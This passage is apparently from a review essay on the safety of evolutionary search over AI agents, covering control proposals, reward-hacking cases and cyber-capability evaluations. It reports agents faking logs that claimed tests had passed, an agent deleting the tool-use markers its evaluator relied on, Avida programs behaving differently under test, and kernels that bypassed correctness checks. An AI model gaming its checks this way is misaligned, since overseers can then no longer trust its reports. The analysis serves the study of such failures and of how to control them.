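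The program replaced each bankrupt agent with a mutated copy of one of the five most profitable survivors. The language model made the mutations by rewriting the parent's prompt, without access to the market's rules. In a third version, the program replaced two randomly chosen agents every round, regardless of performance. The researchers ran each version ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

| Version | Accuracy, first and last rounds | Tokens per answer, first and last rounds |
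|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

When tokens cost money, accuracy collapsed, even though nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote out their reasoning used more tokens and were right more often, so selection against long answers also lowered accuracy. The agents received no feedback and had no memory between rounds, so they could not have planned the collapse. The apparent improvement under random replacement was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewriting itself may have favoured more careful prompts.

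The result partly supports Müller and colleagues, because it shows that control over reproduction does not guarantee control over every trait. But the researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that reasoning and accuracy go together, and the experiment doesn't show that greater ability makes an agent less controllable. A direct test would select agents for ability over many generations and measure how reliably they accept being shut down, without selecting for that acceptance.

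Gradient training can also change traits that nobody meant to change. Pilgrim and colleagues cite work in which training models to write insecure code made them misaligned in other ways, and training for human approval produced flattery at the expense of accuracy. An incomplete score can cause such unintended changes whether it is used to choose which agents to copy or to adjust a network's weights.

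### Reading code and tracing lineages

When evolution works on text or code, people can read the results, which helps with control. In the market that charged for tokens, the evolved prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". A careful reader would notice from those phrases that the agents had stopped showing their work. The researchers could also trace every agent's ancestry. In eight of the ten runs in that market, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

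A person can compare a program produced by AlphaEvolve or the Darwin Gödel Machine with its archived parent, reverse a suspicious edit and test the program again, much as Lenski's group reversed a single mutation in Avida. A developer using gradient training can also save earlier versions of a model, but two versions may differ by billions of small weight changes with no obvious meaning.

How much this helps depends on what evolves. Evolution strategies change a network's weights, so their results are just as hard to read as those of other trained networks. If a search produces a new kind of neural network, the result could be even harder to understand, because many tools for interpreting networks work only on particular designs, as Ecoffet and colleagues point out. The networks that evolved in Geb, an artificial world, were obscure even to the person who built it.

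Readable code can also rely on an unreadable component. Most of what a Darwin Gödel Machine agent does depends on a language model trained with gradients. Someone who read the evolved instructions to calculate silently might suspect that accuracy had dropped, but would have to test the agents to learn that it had fallen to 10 percent. The number of versions also makes it hard to read them all, since even this small experiment produced 1,751 prompts.

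Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are hard to trace, because a small early change can send a run in a different direction and repeating the run may not produce the same result. This makes causes harder to establish, but investigators with a complete record of a run can follow it even if they can never repeat it. They would know which edits led to a harmful agent, though perhaps not why those edits spread.

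If a developer could achieve the same improvement by evolving a program or by retraining the model that the program uses, the evolved program would usually be easier to inspect than the retrained model. This advantage disappears if evolution changes the model's weights instead.

### Safeguards and thresholds

Müller and colleagues propose three protections. The first would gate replication, so that an AI system cannot copy itself without permission. The second would treat variants of a model as genetic material, which regulators could track. The third would change selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want central human control over reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Such control would be very difficult for models whose weights are already public, since nobody can recall every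 copy.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but think regulators cannot use it without measurable thresholds. They would assess the whole system around a model for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
- Changes to its prompts, memory, code or other parts persist in later versions.
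- It has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting code or merging models.
- Something selects among the variants, whether a test, a market or success at evading controls.
- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser, cloud computers or a robot.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, and its agents can run commands. But the agents do not decide when to reproduce, because a fixed program outside them picks the parents. If an agent gained control of that program, the system would become much more like an ecosystem, even if test scores stayed the same.

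Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools and model changes. Before release, developers would have to ensure that agents couldn't acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. The proposal also calls for sandboxes, independent logs of risky actions, and shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. These rules are more specific than a general call for human control, but most are simple prohibitions or requirements. The proposal doesn't specify how often an agent may fail a shutdown test, or how much variation is too much.

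Other safeguards would act during the search. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviours known to be safe, limiting how much complexity or novelty each step can add, and using monitors that need little compute to pass suspicious cases to more capable ones. They claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. They do not prove this, and it may not always hold. A better sandbox could make a search safer without reducing its speed or novelty.

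Ecoffet and colleagues propose a way to measure whether such steering works. Researchers would give MAP-Elites a list of desirable cells and a list of forbidden ones. The search would have to find good solutions for the desirable cells without ever discovering a high-scoring solution for a forbidden one. A simpler version would look for as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall. These tests are stricter than filtering the final results, which matters because some candidates could do damage the first time anyone runs them.

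Changing the selection pressures carries a risk. If developers use a test for deception to choose parents, they will select honest agents, but also deceptive agents that the test fails to detect. To check for this, they could hold out a second set of tests from the selection process. If scores rose on the first test but not on the held-out tests, the agents would probably be adapting to the first test rather than becoming more honest. But if developers kept using the held-out tests to choose between runs, those tests would gradually become part of the selection too.

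## What evolutionary searches have done to the tests that guide them

Selection keeps a candidate for its score, however it got that score. Suppose a search tests 1,000 programs. The best program that works as intended scores 60 out of 100, and another scores 100 because of a bug in the evaluator. A random pick would almost never land on the second program, but a search that keeps the best scorer will pick it every time and fill the next generation with its copies. This is evaluator exploitation, which researchers also call reward hacking or objective hacking. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) adds that a loophole is often easier to reach than the result the designer wanted.

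### Early cases

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" collects 32 stories, some from as early as the 1990s. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that reached a high speed by falling over. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, was once used to fix a sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg's repair passed by making the program always return an empty list. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its rivals.

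The story most relevant to safety testing comes from Avida, where programs copy themselves faster if they perform certain tasks. Charles Ofria of Michigan State University wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent.

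Copying speeds stayed level at first, then started to rise. Ofria eventually realised he had used the same inputs in every test. Programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied faster outside it.

He changed the test inputs to vary at random, as they did in the ordinary world. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising. Some programs used the random inputs to perform a speed-raising task only some of the time. A program that performed the task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting, during the run, any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

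Avida's programs are far too simple to know that anyone is testing them, but selection using an imperfect test was enough to produce behaviour that would look like deceit in a person. The stories don't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best of 90 submissions.

### Sakana's evolved GPU code

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolution to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the usual versions of common operations (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Outside analysts could not confirm this, and Sakana apologised the same month. The search had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.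 Before the announcement, the company had found and discarded other results that exploited the evaluation by reusing earlier answers, but it had missed the memory flaw.

The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard benchmark. When the researchers excluded the flawed tasks, more than a third of the total, the average fell to 1.49 times. One kernel that had appeared to be 124 times faster than the original had the value 1.0 written in for a step whose answer, in that task, was always 1.0.

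Some of the lost speedup was real and didn't come from cheating, because many of the excluded tasks had a slow original program. In one, that program did a full matrix multiplication although nearly all the entries in one matrix were zero, and a kernel that skipped the wasted work was 51 times faster. A speedup over such a slow program is weak evidence of how well the system writes kernels.

This kind of cheating doesn't require evolution either. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common tricks in kernels written by language models, such as writing a kernel but never running it. A model could produce any of these tricks in a single attempt.

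### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

Sakana also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own code. Its language model sometimes wrote a fake log showing that every test had passed, when it had never run the tests. The log stayed in the model's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested, according to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

Zhang and colleagues set up a separate run to evolve agents that would not invent tool use. An agent could score up to 2 points, first for not inventing any tool use and then for really using tools every time it called the language model. The agent's code recorded a special marker whenever it used a tool, and the evaluator checked whether the model had imitated these markers in its own text. In 150 rounds, the best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes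 in its lineage, but it still invented tool use. Its code no longer recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the evaluator could not detect the invented tool use.

The evaluator gave this agent full marks, so the failure did not show in the score. The researchers found it by reading the stored lineage, which included the edit that removed the markers. The edit was short and readable, and a perfect score after two changes probably prompted them to look. An exploit that raised the score by a few percent might have stayed in the archive unnoticed.

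The agents in this run exploited the evaluator even though its code was hidden from them. Zhang and colleagues found that exploitation was more frequent when agents could see the code, but they don't say how much more.

### Safety before and after agents learn from experience

A genuine improvement to an agent can also damage something that nobody is scoring. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in agents that store a short lesson after each task and look up the three most relevant lessons before a new one. These agents evolve only in a loose sense, because there is no population and the language model's weights stay fixed. All the lessons in the main experiments came from harmless tasks.

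The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and measured how often the agents carried them out. They tested seven language models on three benchmarks, and the rate rose in all 21 combinations. The average rise was about 12 percentage points on BrowserART (a test of web browsing), 8 points on a test of household tasks, and 3 points on another web test.

Longer prompts might have caused the change, since they can distract a model. To check, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra general instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful BrowserART requests that succeeded. Here the agents kept adding lessons as they worked.

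| Model | Before | With lessons | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the lessons made the agents less safe, and looking up more lessons made them even less safe. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the lessons explain how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. When agents also met harmful tasks and stored lessons about refusing them, they became safer but also refused harmless requests.

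Some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence. In some cases, a lesson only corrected the format of an agent's output, which let the agent finish a harmful task it had previously tried and failed to complete. This was the main cause in 39 percent of the household cases the researchers examined for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and in 9 percent of its BrowserART cases. An agent that fails at a harmful task through incompetence scores as safe on these tests, so almost any method of improving agents could make them look less safe.

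*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment that is closer to evolutionary search. Working with Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, Roesner and Kohno added benchmark tasks involving self-signed certificates, with which a website's operator vouches for the site's identity. The system then added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited it and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. Evolution on a clean benchmark removes such an instruction only if following it lowers the score.

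### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers and found that evolution strategies exploited the reward less than the reinforcement learning method GRPO did. Each question had a shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for a primary colour. The reward depended only on how close the model's answer was to that length, so three random symbols would earn as much as "Red".

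GRPO sometimes produced models that answered with short strings of nonsense symbols when the researchers used little or no penalty for moving away from the original model. Raising the penalty stopped this. Evolution strategies used no such penalty and achieved rewards about as high, but never produced nonsense.

Qiu and colleagues offer two reasons. One is that GRPO adds randomness at every token, which gives it many chances to produce a symbol that earns a reward. Training then reinforces that symbol.

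The other reason is that evolution strategies improve the average score of many slightly different networks, so an exploit has to keep working under small random changes to the weights. Suppose an exploit scores 1 in one copy out of ten but only 0.2 in the rest, because the changes disrupt it. Its average is 0.28, so the search favors a solution without the exploit that scores 0.9 in every copy. Averaging protects only against fragile exploits, and AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine don't use it, because they score each program individually.

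The evidence is thin because it comes from one model and one task with an unusually easy loophole. Qiu and colleagues report two evolutionary settings in detail, with four runs of each. Even if evolutionary runs exploited the loophole 31 percent of the time, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no exploitation in eight runs. They also don't say how many of the GRPO runs went wrong, and they present their wider explanation of why the two methods differ as a hypothesis.

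### The comparison that is missing

The closest thing to a matched comparison for searches that evolve programs comes from work on GPU code. Lange and colleagues used the same 200 tasks to compare their evolutionary system with Kevin-32B, a model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels. They measured speedups but did not count how often each method exploited a flaw in the tests, and the two systems used different language models.

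A better experiment would start with one language model and an evaluator with known flaws. One copy would write the variations in an evolutionary search. A second copy would be trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with the same computing budget. A third would make independent attempts and keep the best, to show how much exploitation comes simply from picking the top score. A stricter checker, hidden from all three methods, would then count the exploits.

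The evidence on loss of safety has the same gap. Pu and colleagues cite work in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety, but Zhao and colleagues did not include fine-tuning in their comparison. There is good evidence that evolutionary searches exploit flawed evaluators, but very little on whether they do so more than gradient training.

### Held-out tests and acceptance tests

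One remedy is to test the winners on tasks that the search never used. Zhang and colleagues did this by testing the winners from each of their two programming benchmarks on the other.

| Agent | Score on SWE-bench | Score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench | 50.0% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot | 24.5% | 30.7% |

"Darwin Gödel Machine" presents both transfers as evidence of general skill. The evidence is convincing for the agent evolved on SWE-bench, which did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved there. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench. It may have specialised in Polyglot's tasks, which mostly involve a single file, or it may have learned quirks of the test. A held-out score alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

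Lange and colleagues tested their kernels on inputs of new sizes. Kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while kernels for a more complex operation kept theirs. A benchmark with only one input size, like the original KernelBench, would not have shown this.

An acceptance test is a check that a change must pass before it becomes part of the system. Pu and colleagues report results for TeSearch, a method for finding small but effective sets of tests. On a coding agent called mini-swe-agent, TeSearch's tests rejected 59.9 percent of revisions that changed the agent's behaviour, compared with 25.3 percent for the project's own tests. TeSearch's tests still let through about 40 percent of these revisions, and they wrongly rejected 4.0 percent of revisions that left the behaviour unchanged. If they caught harmful changes at the same rate, and independently, they would have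 only an 8 percent chance of catching five harmful changes out of five. In an evolutionary search, any harmful revision that got through could become a parent of later versions.

Lange and colleagues also used language models to screen kernels before running them, which raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent for the main type of calculation. But the screening models looked for ordinary programming errors, and they were right only 73 to 82 percent of the time during tuning. Screening saves computing time, but a long search could find ways past these models, as it could with any other evaluator.

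Some methods limit the damage from reusing the same tests by dividing an overall allowance for error among the updates. With an allowance of 5 percent and 50 planned updates, for example, each update might get 0.1 percent, so it would need much stronger evidence than if it were the only one. This guards against lucky scores, but not against a flawed test that gives the same wrong answer every time.

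Letting the evaluator evolve too can make matters worse. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an evaluator and an agent's skills evolved together. Without fixed reference points, one of the measures ended up passing almost everything. The search should therefore be unable to change at least part of the evaluator. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change the evaluator's code, but they could edit the code that recorded the markers it relied on. Recording tool use outside the agents' code would have blocked that exploit.

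## Would evolutionary search reach dangerous capabilities first?

A program that fools its evaluator scores higher without gaining any new ability. A search for a dangerous capability therefore needs an evaluator that is hard to fool, automatic, and cheap to run. It also needs a starting system good enough that some variants do better than others, and enough trials to find those variants. Computer security meets these conditions much better than biology does, but ordinary training has already produced models that can break into a well-defended test network.

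### What makes a capability searchable

Selection requires differences in score. When Avida rewarded only its hardest function, every program scored zero and the search had nothing to select. Selection also fails when every variant can already do the task. Language models have widened the useful range between these extremes, because they can at least sometimes do tasks that random programs never could.

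A search can go no faster than its evaluator, so a search that relies on a person to judge its results is limited by how fast that person can read them. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, modified and tested its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

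Slow tests have the same effect. A thousand trials of 100 seconds each take about 28 hours if they run one after another. A thousand trials of two weeks each take 38 years, and running 100 at a time still takes 20 weeks.

### Computer security and biology

Software testers have used a form of evolutionary search, coverage-guided fuzzing, for more than a decade. A fuzzer feeds altered inputs to a program and records which parts of the program's code each input causes to run. If an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer stores it to alter again later. If the program crashes, the fuzzer has found a fault. The stored inputs form an archive, and the rule for keeping them resembles novelty search because an input can be kept without causing a crash.

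Suppose a program checks the first three characters of a file one at a time, and crashes only if they spell BUG. Each character can take 256 values, so a random file spells BUG about once in 16.8 million tries. A fuzzer that changes one of the three characters at a time needs about 768 tries to get the B. It keeps that file because the program went on to check the second character. Each remaining letter takes about 768 more tries, for a total of roughly 2,300. If the program compared all three characters in a single step, the fuzzer would get no signal that the B was correct and would lose this advantage.

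A fuzzer is useful to defenders, who run it on their own software, but it is much less capable than an AI system that can break into unfamiliar networks. It searches one program at a time and gets no better at searching the next. Computers can also check whether more general agents succeed, however. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of security skills, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, and the evaluator only has to compare the agent's answer with that text.

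In biology, the decisive test is usually laboratory work. Living things take time to grow, and someone has to prepare the materials and repeat the experiment when it fails. A search could use a computer model of the biology as its evaluator, but it would tend to find the model's mistakes, much as Sakana's search found a flaw in its evaluation code. A written exam is quick to mark, but it measures only what a system knows. To learn whether an AI system helps people carry out laboratory work, researchers have to test it with people in a laboratory.

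Evolutionary search can still help with some biology problems where a computer can score the answer. AlphaEvolve, for example, reduced one type of DNA-sequencing error. Automated laboratories could also shorten the tests. For now, though, evolutionary search is a much more plausible route to dangerous abilities in computer security than in biology.

### What ordinary training has already produced

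The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network, and a second model soon followed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* quotes the institute's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

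The new network, Zero Energy, was meant to be much harder. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that earlier test networks had a weak path built in for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none. The institute spent five months building it with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
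|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its test networks before. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's framework.

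Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate was above about 78 percent, but only on this network and under the conditions of the test. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results don't reflect what the public versions would do, because the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

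A second evaluator also found a large jump between models. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware as well as in simulations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates on the tests with real systems:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Evolutionary search could improve the results of models this capable, but probably not on every challenge. GPT-6.2 Astra has no failures on Zero Energy, so a search could only make its successes quicker or cheaper. It solves none of the Elite challenges, so a search that scored only success or failure would have nothing to build on at the start. Search is more promising on the Medium and Hard challenges, because the model solves some and fails others.

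Even there, trials of this kind are expensive. If each cost as much as a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, testing 500 variants of an agent once each would cost $84,000. A single pass or fail would also be weak evidence of which variant was better. Partial credit would help, and the institute's earlier network allows it because testers can count each of its 32 steps separately. But comparisons on other tasks, with equal budgets, suggest that evolving a population of agents might work little better than repeatedly improving the best one.

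### Ability added after release

The strongest remaining reason for concern is that people can run a search on top of a model that its developer has already tested and released. They need no training cluster and may not need access to the model's weights. Sander ran his 28-dollar circle-packing search overnight on a home computer, with about 400 lines of Python. Such a small search won't necessarily discover anything. When Sander tried another type of optimisation problem, three-quarters of the model's attempts failed to produce usable code.

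Ren and colleagues separate improvements to a model from improvements to its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around it. Scaffold improvements are usually faster to make and easier to reverse than model improvements. They also leave the model unchanged, so a safety rule that applies only when a developer trains a new model would not cover them. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its agents by changing their scaffolds.

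Some of the gain from any scaffold may come from letting the model work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this for the AI Security Institute. They gave models larger token budgets, summarised earlier work when it became too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over the largest budget testers commonly use.

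| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The comparison is uneven because the budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew 78-fold, while the budget for SWE-Bench Pro less than doubled. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems. A larger budget doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a medical test, scores rose by only 0.3 points when the budget grew more than 600-fold.

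For security, the institute used 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the rate of improvement there as

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

and counted a model as still improving if g was at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. A model that rose from 60 to 61 percent over the last doubling would have a g of about 3.3. The threshold is low, so the result doesn't imply that large gains remained. It does mean that the tests had not found the models' limits.

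Submitting repeated answers made a larger difference on some tests. Success rose by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam between the first submission and the best result. On the exam, models that found out whether each answer was right gained 25.2 points, compared with 9.3 for models that did not. These figures count a task as solved if any submission was correct. Someone without an answer key might not know which submission to use, so the practical gain could be smaller. In computer security, the target system often shows whether an attempt worked, so this kind of search is more useful there.

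Newer models benefited more from large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks more reliably. Tests with a small, fixed budget may therefore underestimate ability by more with each new generation of models. McFadyen and colleagues also deliberately used simple methods, so a specialised scaffold might raise scores further.

It's hard to tell how much a scaffold contributes beyond the extra computing it uses. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested several scaffolds on puzzle environments and reported that, within each configuration of one benchmark, higher-scoring scaffolds also cost more to run. The extra computing could explain the higher scores, but better agents also cost more because they reach later levels and keep working. For someone assessing danger, the total gain matters more than how much of it comes from the scaffold or the computing, since an attacker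 can use both.

Developers' safety frameworks address part of this problem. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for testing models with the best scaffolds then available, but such tests cannot cover scaffolds invented later. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out ability had accumulated. A fixed interval is a sensible backstop, but an overnight search can produce a better scaffold long before the next assessment.

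Safeguards on a hosted model can still apply to a new scaffold, because every request passes through the developer's servers. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber assistance in its tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitoring also considers more context for high-risk users, which matters because a search sends many related requests, and a monitor that checks each request separately could miss the pattern. Models with downloadable weights have no such monitor, so the concern is strongest for them, even if no agent ever copies itself without permission.

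### Looking for abilities nobody listed

Most safety tests measure abilities that somebody thought to list. Automated Capability Discovery searches for the rest by having one language model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the subject. The scientist writes several versions of each task, checks its draft for errors, and adjusts the difficulty according to how easily the subject completes the task. The search then tests the subject several times. It records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently and a weakness if it fails consistently.

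With GPT-4o in both roles, the search found that the model could solve a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. Each task cost about ten cents to create. Lu and colleagues then gave the same 1,330 tasks to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o had also succeeded at nearly all the tasks Llama 3 8B could do, so a collection made for one model can help compare others.

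The choice of scientist changes what the search finds. In the same number of rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, more than twice as many as GPT-4o had produced for itself, and they covered more unusual subjects. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists for this reason. But Sonnet also judged which of its tasks were new enough to keep, so the higher count may simply reflect a looser standard.

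Developers could run such a search before releasing a model, and again when better scaffolds appear. The program can group the results and write a report that points safety testers to surprising successes and failures. Lu and colleagues ran all the generated code in isolated containers. They recommend using the method alongside existing safety tests, not as a replacement.

Evolutionary search has not yet been shown to find dangerous capabilities. The highlighted examples are puzzles, ciphers and invented languages, and every task involved a single exchange of text. Breaking into Zero Energy, by contrast, took many hours of work with tools. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, trying 5,000 proposed tasks once each would cost $840,000, not including the cost of paying people to check the results.

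A search could use less compute by looking for the component skills instead. Irregular already tests these with short tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. But it solved none of the Elite challenges, so a search that found all the component skills could still give a badly wrong estimate of what a model can do by combining them.
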